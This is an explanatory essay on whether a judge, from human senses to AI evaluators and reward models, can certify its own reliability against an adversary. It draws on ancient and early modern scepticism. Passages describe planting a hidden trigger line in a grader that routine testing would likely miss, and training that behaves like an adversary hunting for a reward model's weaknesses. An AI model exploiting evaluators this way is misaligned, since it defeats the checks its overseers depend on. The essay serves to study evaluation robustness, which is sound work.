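# Can a trusted judge certify its own reliability against a worst-case adversary?

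## What does it mean for a judge to certify itself?

Self-certification is the attempt to show that a source of verdicts is reliable using only its own verdicts. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether the senses, memory and reason can be shown to be reliable in this way. Every check on eyesight seems to end with somebody looking at something, and every defence of reasoning uses reasoning. The strongest versions of the argument add an opponent, a deceiving god or demon who may have tampered with the faculty or with what it perceives. The same problem now arises for AI developers, who use language models to grade the output of other language models, sometimes of the same model, and need to know how far to trust the grades.

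A judge is any faculty, procedure, person or model whose verdicts people use to decide whether something is true, correct or acceptable. Eyesight, spelling checkers and courts are all judges in this broad sense.

Most judges can be overruled by another judge, as when a dictionary shows that a spelling checker has flagged a correct word. A criterion of truth is the final judge, which people use to test other claims and above which they recognise no further test. In *The Problem of the Criterion*, the philosopher Chisholm (1982) took three conditions for such a criterion from Cardinal Mercier, a scholastic writer on certainty. It must be internal, because a doubter can always ask why anyone should believe an outside authority. It must be objective, which rules out a feeling of being sure. And it must be immediate, resting on no further ground, because otherwise the search for grounds would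 never end.

If those conditions hold, nobody is left to examine the criterion of truth, so self-certification is the only certification available. A spelling checker doesn't need to certify itself, because we can check it against a dictionary.

### Being reliable and showing it

A judge's reliability is how often its verdicts are right over a stated range of cases. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) defined the reliability of sense perception as a tendency to produce mostly true beliefs in the kinds of situations people typically find themselves in, and he expressly excluded what he called a "demon-world". Eyesight can therefore be reliable in Alston's sense even if a demon could fool it at will, as long as no demon is doing so.

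In the study of measurement, "reliability" often means consistency. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, define test–retest reliability as a judge's agreement with itself when it evaluates the same items again, and they point out that a judge that always picks the first of two answers would score perfectly. Consistency is attractive partly because anyone can measure it from the verdicts alone, without knowing the right answers, but for the same reason it can't show whether the verdicts are right.

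A certificate is evidence of a judge's reliability that would not be available if the judge were unreliable. If anyone can buy a medical diploma from a printer, for example, the diploma doesn't certify even an excellent doctor who earned hers, because a quack could have the same one.

A judge can therefore be reliable even if no certificate of its reliability exists. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) makes this distinction for evaluators of AI systems. It models each evaluator by the differences between inputs that the evaluator can detect. Confirming that an evaluator detects enough of them would require a more discerning evaluator, whose own adequacy is also uncertified. The paper concludes that limited agents can never fully establish whether an evaluator is adequate, not that there is no fact of the matter. Chisholm quotes Spinoza on a similar point, that a person can know something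 without knowing that he knows it.

Some of the disagreement over self-certification comes from an ambiguity in the word "showing." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* distinguishes epistemic showing, which requires a good argument with justified premises, from dialectical showing, which requires an argument that a particular audience accepts as sound. On some theories of justification, a reliable faculty can supply justified premises about its own reliability, and so succeed at epistemic showing. But the argument won't persuade someone who doubts the faculty, because that person will also doubt the premises. A certificate has to distinguish reliable judges from unreliable ones, so it isn't enough for a reliable judge to have a sound argument.

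### A grader marks itself

Suppose a program grades sums. Given a statement such as "47 + 38 = 85", it returns "correct" or "incorrect". Someone then enters "this grader is reliable". Here is what five versions of the program, one sound and four broken, might return.

| Grader | 42 + 36 = 78 | 47 + 38 = 85 | 42 + 36 = 79 | "This grader is reliable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds properly | correct | correct | incorrect | correct |
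| Forgets to carry | correct | incorrect | incorrect | correct |
| Accepts everything | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Reverses every mark | incorrect | incorrect | correct | correct |
| Rejects everything | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |

The grader that forgets to carry works out 47 + 38 as 75, but that fault doesn't stop it from marking a sentence about graders "correct". The sentence is false of the reversing grader, so a proper assessment would be "incorrect", which the grader reverses to "correct". Four of the five programs endorse themselves, but only one of those four is reliable.

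According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Reid argued in the eighteenth century that asking a man whether he is honest is useless, because he will say yes whether or not he is.

By contrast, a reader who can add can use the three columns of sums to tell all five graders apart. But that reader is a second judge, brought in from outside. Someone who can't add has no way to pick the good one from the five rows of marks.

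Is the self-endorsement worth anything at all? That depends on how the faults come about. Suppose that 90 per cent of graders are sound, that a sound one always endorses itself, and that faults are accidents, half of which would make the grader return "incorrect" about itself. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a self-endorsing grader is sound is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95,

a small gain on 0.9. Now suppose instead that an opponent picks the fault. The opponent will avoid any fault that leads the grader to denounce itself, so every broken grader endorses itself as well, and the probability becomes

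0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9.

The answer "correct" gives no evidence about whether the grader is sound, because the opponent's choice has made a broken grader as likely to give that answer as a sound one. For the answer to be a certificate in the strict sense, a broken grader must have zero chance of giving it.

### Forged cases and altered judges

An adversary can attack a judge in two ways. One is to choose or forge the cases that reach it. An adversary who knows about the forgotten carries can send the grader only easy sums on the day the inspector visits, and sums with carrying when money depends on the marks. The adversary can also smudge a 1 so that the scanner reads a 7, and the grader gives the right mark to a sum that nobody wrote.

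The other way is to alter the judge. The opponent adds a line to the judge's program that passes any statement containing the number 6,113, and leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

Computer security draws much the same division. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes attacks that feed hostile inputs to a system from attacks that manipulate its training data or the model itself. One example of a hostile input is an image of a stop sign, changed so that an unmodified vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign. The taxonomy also sorts attackers by what they can do, what they have access to and how much they know. This is sensible because calling a system secure against attack means very little unless you say which attacks.

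Self-certification is much harder when the adversary can alter the judge than when it can only forge cases. A judge that faces forged cases still has its own workings intact, and might catch a forgery by asking for a second look or comparing cases. If the adversary has altered the judge, any second look is also done by the altered judge. The philosophers' demon usually has both powers, without limit. Computer scientists call an adversary unbounded when they place no limit on its computation.

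### Average case and worst case

A cheap lock on a busy street may stop 999 of every 1,000 passers-by who try the handle, but a burglar who knows the design can open it every time. Which of these facts should matter to the owner depends on who is likely to come to the door.

The two measures are easy to write down. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of ordinary cases that are of type *x*, and let *c*(*x*) be 1 if the judge gets such a case right and 0 if it does not. Then

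average-case reliability = Σ *p*(*x*) *c*(*x*), summed over all ordinary cases,

worst-case reliability = the minimum of *c*(*x*) over every case that the adversary can produce.

If the adversary can alter the judge too, the minimum is also taken over every alteration the adversary can make. A worst-case adversary finds that minimum by picking the most damaging case or corruption, so a guarantee has to hold for every case and corruption available to it.

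The gap between the two numbers can be nearly 100 percentage points. Suppose the grader with the planted line goes wrong on one ordinary sum in 1,000. Its average-case reliability is 99.9 per cent, but its worst-case reliability is zero, because whoever planted the line can trigger it at will. Routine testing would probably not reveal the problem, since the chance that 200 randomly chosen sums all fail to trigger the line is 0.999 to the power 200, or about 82 per cent.

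Average-case reliability is a legitimate standard, and it is what people usually mean when they call a thermometer or a witness reliable. Alston's definition is also average-case, since he considers only the situations that people normally meet. A worst-case standard makes sense when somebody, or some process, is looking for the cases that fail.

### AI judges, reward models and self-evaluation

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of models. Developers usually set one up just by writing instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reprints an influential example from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The instructions tell the model to act as an impartial judge of two answers to a user's question, to weigh helpfulness, accuracy and several other qualities, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. The model writes a short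 explanation, then picks one answer or declares a tie. The developer has only asked the model to be impartial, and can't tell from a verdict of "A" whether it was.

A reward model produces scores that serve as the training signal for another model. Lambert describes the standard recipe. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then take a language model, add a small output layer that turns its internal state into a single number *r*, and train it so that those numbers predict the choices people made:

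P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

With a lead of 2 points, for instance, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88 per cent of the time. The other model is then trained. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point, but no person reviews each score. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". It is also close to a criterion of truth, because for the model in training a good answer is roughly whatever the reward model scores highly. Since training searches for high scores, it is more like an adversary looking for the reward model's weaknesses than like ordinary users who come across them by chance.

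People rely on AI judges mainly because the alternative is human experts, whom *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes as the gold standard for assessing a model's output, but prohibitively costly and time-consuming. In the AI judges' favour, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a finding by Zheng that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time on general chat tasks, though other researchers have since measured a long list of failures.

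A good judge can also get better results from existing models. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled many AI agents' attempts at the tasks in Terminal-Bench V2, a public benchmark. At least one attempt succeeded on 98.9 per cent of the tasks, so a perfect judge that picked the best attempt each time would have nearly solved the benchmark without anyone training a better agent. Their AI judge scored 86.5 per cent.

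Self-evaluation covers two practices that people tend to confuse: a model may grade its own output, or a company may evaluate its own product. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) advises against the first because models tend to favour their own answers. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compares the second with a firm auditing its own accounts, and argues that better methods cannot remove the difficulty because the company is still evaluating itself. Self-grading calls a model's verdicts about itself into question, and when a company evaluates its own product, its motives are in question as well. A company could do both at once by using its model to grade that same model.

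### The question in its exact form

An adversary may choose the most damaging cases or corruption within its stated powers. Can a judge facing this adversary use only its own verdicts to produce evidence of its reliability that it could not have produced if it were unreliable?

The adversary's powers allow a set of situations, each consisting of a judge (sound or altered) and the cases that reach it. A record of verdicts certifies the judge only if the judge is reliable in every allowed situation that would produce that record. The grader's "correct" about itself fails this test in three ways. Giving the adversary more power can only add situations to the set, so it never makes certification easier.

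A judge that cannot certify its own reliability may still be reliable. The grader that adds properly can give itself no better certificate than the one that accepts everything, but it is still a good grader. If we treated every judge that cannot certify itself as unreliable, we would reject this grader too.

Whether anyone else could check the judge is a separate question. A teacher with an answer key can tell all five graders apart with three sums. She is also a judge, so a sceptic could ask who checked her, but for most purposes that is a much smaller worry than the one she has removed. For a criterion of truth that meets Mercier's conditions, there is no such teacher. Where AI judges fall between these two cases depends on the work they grade. A person can mark a sample of sums in a few minutes, while a long technical argument might take a specialist weeks to check, if any specialist can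 check it at all.

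## Why have philosophers held that no judge can vouch for itself?

Philosophers have long used two arguments to show that a judge of last resort cannot certify itself. One starts from the possibility that a false case might look exactly like a true one. The other starts from the fact that anyone defending such a judge has to rely on it to do so. Ancient writers mostly made these arguments separately. Descartes combined them in the seventeenth century, which made them much harder to answer.

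### Every true impression could have a false twin

The first argument comes from a dispute between two schools in Athens. The Stoics, followers of Zeno of Citium (who died around 262 BC), thought that people could reach knowledge that no experience or argument would dislodge. The Academics, who ran the school that Plato had founded, attacked this claim for most of two centuries. The main record of the dispute is Cicero's *Academica*, from the 40s BC, available in H. Rackham's 1933 translation at the online library Attalus. Cicero sided with the Academics, but in the dialogue he had an able advocate, the general Lucullus, defend the Stoic theory of knowledge.

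The Stoics divided belief into two stages. First a person has an impression, which is how things strike her: that there is an orange on the table, say. Then she assents to the impression or withholds assent. Some impressions, the Stoics held, are such that anyone who assents to them is bound to be right. They called these cognitive impressions and made them the criterion of truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cicero* gives the definition in three clauses, which come to this. A cognitive impression

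1. comes from something that is the case,
2. reproduces the relevant features of that thing accurately, and
3. is of a kind that could not have come from what is not the case.

Truth alone is not enough, because a madman's hallucination may happen to match the world. Shogry's *Creating a Mind Fit for Truth* gives a more ordinary example. On a Friday, a student mistakenly reads the Saturday timetable and expects a train at 12:15. Friday's train is due at 11:45 but is running half an hour late, so he catches it. His belief was true only because the delay offset his mistake, and on Shogry's account the second clause excludes it.

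The third clause caused the trouble. According to Shogry, there is evidence that the Stoics added it only after Arcesilaus, who became head of the Academy around 268 BC, attacked an earlier version of the definition. Lucullus explains the clause by saying he wants something that appears so true to him that it could not appear the same way if it were false. Similarly, but on a larger scale, a certificate of a judge's reliability has to be one that could not appear the same way if the judge were unreliable.

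The Academics accepted this demand and argued that nothing meets it. In Cicero's report the argument runs as follows.

1. Some impressions are true and others are false.
2. Nobody can gain knowledge from a false impression.
3. If two impressions do not differ, it cannot be that one gives knowledge and the other does not.
4. For every true impression, there could be a false one exactly like it.
5. So no impression gives knowledge.

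Lucullus says that nobody disputes the second and third steps. The fourth contradicts the Stoics' third clause, and the Academics put most of their effort into arguing for it. They also counted two impressions as alike whenever nobody could tell them apart, even if the two were not identical.

The Academics' simplest cases were look-alikes, such as twins, eggs, and the marks that one signet ring leaves in several pieces of wax. If you see one twin and take him for the other, your impression is false, and it may be just like the one you would have had from the right man. But look-alikes don't show that every true impression could have a false one just like it, since an only child, for example, has no twin to be confused with.

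Dreams and madness go further, because they can produce a false impression to match almost any true one. A sleeper's mind produces impressions with no object present. The Academics compared this with shivering. People shiver and turn pale whether they feel a private dread or face something terrifying, and the two kinds of shivering may not differ at all. In the same way, an impression that the mind made by itself might be just like one that the world caused.

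The Academics' most ambitious case involved a god. The Stoics believed that gods send dreams and oracles, so they had to admit that a god can make a false impression persuasive. The Academics asked why a god could not also make one that comes very close to the truth, then one that a person could tell from the truth only with extreme difficulty, and finally one that does not differ from the truth at all. They did not claim that any god does this. The possibility was enough for their argument, because the third clause of the definition is about what could happen.

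Lucullus answers that nobody has granted that a god can do everything, or that he would do this if he could. He also objects to the small steps, since the fact that things can be very alike doesn't imply that they can be exactly alike. He has a point, because a forger who can fool a bank clerk may still be unable to fool a laboratory, and a series of slightly better forgeries need not end in a perfect one. The Academics need a god with unlimited skill, in other words an unbounded adversary, to get their fourth step from this case.

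### Can the expert tell the difference?

The Stoics' direct reply was that no two things are exactly alike, so there is always some difference to find, and practice helps people find it. Lucullus points out that painters notice things in shadows that other people miss, and that a trained listener can name the play from the flute-player's first note. He also mentions poultry keepers on Delos who could look at an egg and say which hen had laid it. On this view, someone who can't yet tell twins apart should train his eye and withhold assent until he can.

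Cicero answered that it makes no difference whether two impressions are identical or only indistinguishable to us. A difference we can't detect can't guide our assent. Practice helps people detect finer differences, and the egg experts had become very good at it, but however skilled someone becomes, there may be another pair of eggs he can't tell apart.

The two sides had a similar exchange over dreams. Lucullus said that dreams lack the clarity of waking life and that people dismiss them as soon as they wake up. Cicero replied that the important thing is how a dream seems to people while they are having it, not what they think of it afterwards, because they have to decide whether to assent during the dream.

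A different reply would be that a wise person need not be able to tell good impressions from bad ones by inspecting them. Scholars disagree about whether the Stoics meant this. On what Shogry calls the internalist interpretation, cognitive impressions have a clarity and detail that no others have, so a person can recognise them by inspection. The Stoics would then have to deny that anyone ever has a false impression as clear and detailed as a true one, which is hard to believe given dreams and hallucinations.

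On the externalist interpretation, an impression is cognitive because of how it was caused. Suppose a sober man sees a horse and a feverish man hallucinates one just as vividly. Only the first man's impression has the right causal connection with a horse. An impression with that history could not have been false, so it satisfies the third clause even though it feels the same as the hallucination. The Academics' examples of look-alike impressions therefore don't refute this account, because it classifies impressions by their causes rather than by how they feel.

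An obvious objection to the externalist interpretation is that it leaves a person with nothing to guide her assent. Shogry, who defends the interpretation, answers that a person can become expert in the circumstances that produce cognitive impressions, including the light and her own state of mind. Such an expert asks whether she has learned enough to identify this sort of object, and whether she might be temporarily deranged. If the circumstances are bad, she withholds assent, however sharp the impression. Cicero's Academics taunt the Stoics with their own admission that a wise man in a frenzy assents to nothing, because he can see no distinction between his impressions. On Shogry's account, this seems less an embarrassment for the Stoics than an example of the expertise he describes.

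Lucullus also suggests that, in assenting, the mind yields to a clear impression as a scale sinks under a weight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to mean that cognitive impressions may affect a properly trained mind differently from false ones. If so, the wise would assent to the right impressions without having to test them.

This is a good account of how somebody could be reliable. Darkness, distance and fever usually have noticeable signs, and a person who has learned to watch for them will avoid most errors. But she can't certify her own reliability this way, because her beliefs that the light is good and that she is sane each rest on another impression. Many deranged people are sure they are sane. And an opponent who can make her seem to see a horse can presumably also make the light seem good.

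In an old story, the Stoic Sphaerus met a real opponent of this kind. King Ptolemy served him pomegranates made of wax, and when Sphaerus reached for one, the king shouted that he had assented to a false impression. Sphaerus answered that he had not assented to their being pomegranates, only to its being reasonable to think that they were. This is a clever defense, but it moves him much closer to the Academics.

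### Sailing to Puteoli

Lucullus argued that the Academic position would make life impossible, because without assent nobody could act, remember anything, practise a craft or keep a promise under torture. He also thought that the Academics had no right to call anything "probable" or "like the truth", since they said that nobody could recognise the truth.

Carneades, who led the Academy in the middle of the second century BC, had already worked out a reply. He divided impressions into those that give certain knowledge and those that do not, and separately into the probable and the improbable. He said that no impression gives certain knowledge, but that many are probable, and that this is enough to live by. Cicero gives the example of a voyage. Nobody boarding a ship knows that he will arrive, but if he is going four miles to Puteoli in calm weather, with a good helmsman and a reliable crew,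 he will probably arrive, so he goes.

Carneades also adjusted the amount of checking to the stakes. Blackson, in *Academic Justifications of Assent*, quotes a report that Carneades compared this to a legal inquiry. In a small matter people question one witness, in a larger one they question several, and in a still more important one they cross-examine each witness on what the others said. Similarly, a persuasive impression is enough for trivial matters. For more important ones it must also fit with related impressions, and for matters that happiness depends on it must survive testing. These checks compare impressions with other impressions, and Carneades did not claim that they guaranteed the result.

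Carneades' successors disagreed about what he had meant. On Charles Brittain's interpretation, now the standard one, Clitomachus thought that an Academic acts on a persuasive impression as if it were true, without taking it to be true. Philo and Metrodorus thought that an Academic believes the impression provisionally and will give it up if somebody refutes him. Blackson finds the view Brittain attributes to Clitomachus implausible, because if a witness's testimony makes a story persuasive, anyone who accepts the testimony already has a reason to think the story is true.

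Antipater, a Stoic, thought the Academics should at least claim to know that nothing can be known, and that they could consistently make this one exception. Carneades refused to make it. He said that people who deny that anything can be known make no exceptions, so they don't know the denial itself either. Cicero therefore holds the denial as he holds his other opinions, as probable. This avoids the contradiction, but it also means that the Academic can't certify his own scepticism.

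Cicero disputes only the claim that some impressions carry a mark that no false impression could carry. He does not object to people trusting their eyes in everyday matters, such as a trip to Puteoli. He says he would not have argued much with a follower of Aristotle, who held that we can grasp an impression that comes from a true object but left out the third clause, that it could not have come from a false one.

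### Proof needs a criterion, and the criterion needs a proof

The second argument concerns circularity and doesn't rely on twins or dreams. Its classic statement comes from Sextus Empiricus, a physician of the second or third century AD who belonged to a rival school of sceptics, the Pyrrhonists. In his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, he supposes that people disagree about what the criterion of truth is. To settle the disagreement they need a criterion they all accept, but they can't have one until they have settled the disagreement.

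If someone simply assumes a criterion, an opponent has the same right to assume a different one. Defending the criterion by appeal to a second one starts an endless regress, because the second needs a defense too. Defending it by appeal to itself is circular. Proof has the same problem. Sextus thinks that neither a proof nor a criterion can be established first, because we need a criterion to tell a sound proof from an unsound one, and a sound proof to show that the criterion is good.

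Unlike the argument about false twins, this one doesn't require Sextus to suggest that the criterion has ever made a mistake or that an error would go unnoticed. Even a perfect criterion would face the same circularity. The argument therefore doesn't establish whether any particular criterion is reliable, and a critic can always ask why people must defend a criterion before using it.

Sextus suspended judgement on whether there is a criterion of truth. He offered his arguments against one as a counterweight to the equally plausible arguments for one. Concluding that there is none would have been a claim of his own, which he would have had to prove. In daily life he followed appearances, which he called a criterion for action, as distinct from a criterion of truth. A Pyrrhonist perceives and thinks as nature leads him to, eats when he is hungry, observes the customs of his country, and practises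 a trade.

### A judge beyond reason

Al-Ghazālī, a Persian theologian, came to a similar circle through a personal crisis, which he describes in *Deliverance from Error* (written around 1100, translated by Richard McCarthy in 1980). As a young man he had noticed that the children of Christians, Jews and Muslims grew up to share their parents' religion. Upbringing seemed to produce belief regardless of what was true, so he looked for beliefs he could not even imagine being wrong about.

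Arithmetic looked to al-Ghazālī like a good candidate for knowledge that could not be shaken, even by someone who controlled what he saw. If a man claimed that three is more than ten and turned a stick into a snake to prove it, al-Ghazālī would wonder how he had done it, but would not doubt that ten is more than three.

Al-Ghazālī then tested the senses. A shadow looks still, but an hour later it is plain that it has been moving all the time. A star looks the size of a gold coin, but we can prove by geometry that it is larger than the earth. He describes this as a conflict between two judges, in which a "reason-judge" overrules the verdict of a "sense-judge".

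Al-Ghazālī then imagines the senses replying that he trusted them until reason judged them false. Perhaps, they say, there is another judge beyond reason, which would overrule reason in the same way if it appeared. The fact that it has not appeared does not prove that it cannot. They give the example of a sleeper, who does not doubt his dream but finds on waking that it had no basis. Some further state might be to waking life as waking life is to a dream. Al-Ghazālī mentions two candidates, the states that Sufi mystics describe and death.

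Reason corrected the senses once, but one case hardly makes it likely that another judge will correct reason. Reason also relied on the senses to make that correction, since astronomers work out a star's size partly by looking at it. The argument would therefore have given al-Ghazālī little cause for alarm if he had wanted to know only whether reason is probably reliable.

But al-Ghazālī was asking for more than that. Hadisi, in *Ghazālī's Transformative Answer to Skepticism*, finds three demands in his account of certain knowledge: that we do not doubt the thing, that we cannot doubt it, and that we can prove that doubting it is impossible. To meet the third, al-Ghazālī would have to prove that no judge stands beyond reason. Any such proof would use the basic concepts and principles of reason, and he is asking whether those are safe. Al-Ghazālī himself writes that only a proof could answer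 the objection, and that a proof could only be built by combining the primary truths he could no longer take for granted.

Hadisi also explains why al-Ghazālī denies that the senses can correct themselves. A stick that looks bent in water looks straight when someone pulls it out. On Hadisi's interpretation, that person then has two conflicting verdicts from the same judge, the senses, and must use reason to choose between them. Reason is better able to check itself, because people can reason about their own reasoning and find contradictions in it. But the absence of contradictions doesn't show that reason's principles are the right ones.

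The crisis lasted nearly two months, during which al-Ghazālī says he was a sceptic in fact, though not in what he professed. He says it ended because God cast a light into his breast, not because of an argument, and he could again accept the self-evident truths of reason "with safety and certainty". He calls such truths "unseekable" because they are already present in the mind, and what is present becomes hidden when people look for it. He still recommends searching until one reaches them, since nobody can then accuse the searcher of neglecting what can be found.

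Many readers conclude that al-Ghazālī gave up on argument and turned to faith. Hadisi objects that this reading does not fit how the crisis began. Al-Ghazālī had distrusted beliefs that other people put into him from outside, so why would he now accept one from a light? How could he know that the light came from God rather than a deceiver? An externalist would reply that he does not need to know, as long as it did come from God, much as the Stoic expert, on one reading, needs only the right causal history.

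Hadisi rejects that interpretation too, because of what al-Ghazālī says later about the Taʿlīmites, a Shia group who held that people need an infallible teacher. Al-Ghazālī objected that there are false teachers as well, so a pupil has to rely on his own fallible judgement to tell a true teacher from a false one. On Hadisi's reading, foundational knowledge is instead justified by acting in certain ways and going through experiences that transform the person. Whichever interpretation is right, al-Ghazālī regained his confidence without a certificate and did not think reason could have supplied one.

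### Descartes's deceiver and Arnauld's circle

In his *Meditations* (1641), Descartes too resolved to set aside whatever he could find any reason to doubt, but he did it on purpose, as a method for finding secure foundations. He says early on that such extreme distrust will do no harm, because the exercise concerns knowledge and not action.

Descartes begins with errors of the senses and moves on to dreams. Hadisi points out that dreams raise less doubt for Descartes than for al-Ghazālī, because Descartes thinks that two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep. To doubt even that, he needs a stronger reason, and he finds it in the thought that a God who can do anything might have made him go wrong every time he adds two and three or counts the sides of a square. To keep this doubt in view when habit pulls him back to his old beliefs, he pretends that a malicious spirit of the greatest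 power and cunning is doing all it can to deceive him.

Even this deceiver cannot make Descartes wrong in believing that he exists while he is thinking. Descartes says he is certain of this because he perceives it clearly and distinctly. A perception is clear when it is present and open to an attentive mind, and distinct when it is so sharply separated from everything else that it contains only what is clear. He proposes as a general rule that whatever he perceives very clearly and distinctly is true. But he cannot rely on the rule while there might be a deceiver, so he tries to rule one out.

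1. He has an idea of an infinite and perfect being.
2. The cause of an idea must have at least as much reality as the idea represents, so only such a being could have caused this one.
3. So God exists.
4. Deception comes from some defect, so a perfect God is no deceiver.
5. A God who is no deceiver would not give him a faculty that goes wrong even when he uses it properly.
6. So whatever he perceives clearly and distinctly is true.

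Descartes published the *Meditations* with objections from early readers and his replies. Antoine Arnauld, a young theologian, objected that we can be sure God exists only because we clearly and distinctly perceive it. But on Descartes's account, we can be sure that clear and distinct perceptions are true only because God exists. Descartes therefore needs the conclusion of his argument before he can trust its first two steps. Philosophers now call this epistemic circularity, and Alston later argued that it also affects our defences of sense perception.

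Descartes knew that circular arguments do not persuade. In the letter dedicating the *Meditations* to the theologians of Paris, he remarks that believers accept God's existence because scripture teaches it, and accept scripture because it comes from God, but that nobody can offer this argument to unbelievers, who would call it circular.

Descartes replied to Arnauld by distinguishing what we are clearly perceiving now from what we remember having clearly perceived before. While Descartes attends to a proof he can't doubt it, and needs no help from God. He needs God later, when he remembers only that he once found it clear. It is more plausible that God answers his later doubt about whether what he saw so clearly was really true than that God guarantees our memories, as some readers have thought, since memory often fails. Yet Descartes also says in the Third Meditation that a God could make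 him go wrong even in what he thinks he sees most plainly with his mind's eye, so the doubt seems to reach present perceptions as well.

Another defence gives Descartes a more modest aim. In *Demons, Dreamers, and Madmen* (1970), Harry Frankfurt argued that Descartes wants to show that careful reasoning never gives us a reason to distrust reasoning. The sceptic says that reason undermines itself by leading us to the thought of a deceiver. Descartes replies that proper reasoning leads instead to a God who does not deceive, which removes the ground for doubt. Another of his replies supports this reading. In it he asks why it should trouble us if something of which we are completely convinced appeared false to God or an angel. But this kind of result shows only that reason is consistent with itself, and a capable deceiver could design a mind that reasons its way to the same result.

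James Van Cleve, in *Foundationalism, Epistemic Principles, and the Cartesian Circle* (1979), tried to break the circle by separating two kinds of certainty. Descartes can be certain of each thing he clearly and distinctly perceives, while he perceives it, without yet being certain of the general rule that all such perceptions are true. He can then be certain of his premises, prove that God exists, and derive the rule without ever using it as a premise.

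If clear and distinct perception gives certainty, Van Cleve's version is probably the best anyone can do for Descartes, and Descartes can come to know that his faculty is reliable. But someone with a corrupted faculty could go through the same six steps, find each just as clear, and reach the same conclusion, so the argument doesn't show that the person who gives it is reliable. Descartes himself thought he had escaped doubt altogether. By the end of the book he has recovered mathematics and, with some cautions, the senses.

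### Hume on a doubt that nobody could cure

A century later, in *Of the Academical or Sceptical Philosophy*, the last section of his first *Enquiry*, Hume considered the plan of doubting all our faculties and then reasoning our way back from some principle that cannot be false. He objected that no principle has a special standing above other self-evident ones, and that even if one did, we could reason beyond it only by using the faculties we had already agreed to doubt. Hume concluded that such a doubt "would be entirely incurable". His second objection applies even if we grant Descartes his certainty that he exists, because he still has to reason from there to God.

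Hume also dismissed the appeal to God's truthfulness. If it guaranteed our senses, he argued, they would never mislead us, and they do. He added that once we doubt that the external world exists, we will have trouble finding any argument for God's existence.

Hume says this doubt would be "incurable" if anybody could attain it, but that plainly nobody can. A sceptic may briefly confuse himself and others, but the first trivial event of the day will end his doubts. Hume did not think that this refutes the sceptic. He says the instinct that makes us expect the future to resemble the past may mislead us, as other instincts may.

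Hume recommends a milder scepticism, in which we start from clear principles, go slowly, review our conclusions often, and keep to subjects that suit our narrow capacities. He lets us go on using our judgment without proof that it is reliable. His contemporary Thomas Reid thought that our faculties deserve much more trust.

### One deceiver for both arguments

Neither argument alone rules out every useful self-check. A judge that meets only an occasional forgery can look again in better light, as the Stoics advised. A circular self-test can still be useful because a faulty judge may fail it, as the grader that rejects everything does when it marks itself "incorrect".

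A judge can't prove its own reliability against an unbounded deceiver by checking itself. The judge's record is everything it has reported so far, including the result of every check on itself. The Academics said that any true impression could have a false twin. The deceiver can create a twin for the whole record by arranging a situation in which the judge is unreliable but the record is the same word for word. Another check doesn't help a judge of last resort. By the circularity argument, the result is one more of the judge's own verdicts, so it only makes the record longer. The deceiver can create a twin for any longer record too, so no number of checks will give the judge a record that only a reliable judge could have produced.

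What a judge can know for certain depends on the deceiver's powers. Al-Ghazālī's wonder-worker controls what people see but doesn't affect arithmetic. Descartes's God could have made the mind itself go wrong, so a person could be mistaken about sums and about anything used to check them. If a weaker deceiver could corrupt at most three of every ten observations, a majority vote over ten would always be right, but the judge would still need some way to learn of that limit. Even the strongest deceiver cannot make someone believe "I exist" falsely. John Buridan argued in the fourteenth century that ordinary knowledge of nature needs no guarantee against supernatural interference.

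None of this makes a deceiver likely. A sceptic who wanted to show that our senses or reason are in fact unreliable would need evidence of their mistakes, and would have to use his own senses and reason to collect it.

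## Which assumptions does the argument need?

The argument that no judge can certify its own reliability needs four premises about what the adversary can do and what counts as a certificate. With a fifth premise, about trust, it becomes an argument for scepticism.

1. The adversary can reach every channel that the self-test uses, including the cases, the judge's workings and the record of its verdicts.
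2. The adversary can make a corrupted judge pass the test exactly as a sound one would.
3. Nothing that the judge could add to the test lies beyond the adversary's reach. It has no second witness, no secret random choices and no trusted base, meaning a part of the checking procedure that everyone can assume is sound and out of reach.
4. A certificate must hold against every permitted adversary. Being probably right is not enough.
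5. Nobody should trust a judge that has no certificate.

Premises 1 to 4 imply that no judge can certify itself. A corrupted judge could have produced a record identical to any clean one (premises 1 and 2). The judge can't add anything that would tell the two apart (premise 3), and the possibility that it is corrupted is alone enough to disqualify the record (premise 4).

That argument doesn't use premise 5. Sceptics need the premise because they want to conclude that we shouldn't trust our senses or our reason. Even with that premise, the conclusion is only about trust, not about whether the judge makes mistakes.

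### Removing the premises

If premise 1 is false, the adversary does not control at least one channel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Skepticism* (2009), the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus thought that we can be certain of a ball's size when sight and touch agree about it. Comparing the two senses is a good test against a trickster who uses mirrors to make the ball look larger, but it is useless against an adversary who controls touch as well as sight.

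Premise 2 is a separate assumption because an adversary with access to everything may still lack the skill to use it well. An intruder who could replace any line of a program that marks sums might not know how to write a version that behaves normally during an inspection. Lucullus disputed this premise when he said that nobody had granted that a god can do everything, and that things can be very alike without being exactly alike.

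Premises 1 and 2 concern one particular test, so a judge that can't certify itself with that test might try another. Premise 3 rules out every alternative test. If it is false, the judge may be able to use something the adversary can't predict or alter, such as a private random number. Whether that would still be self-certification depends partly on how the term is defined. A judge that generates its own random numbers and grades its own answers consults no one else, whereas a second witness is clearly another judge.

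Without premise 4, a clean record can be good evidence that a judge is sound even if it isn't a certificate. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a faulty judge would produce the same record.

### What a passed test is worth

By Bayes' rule,

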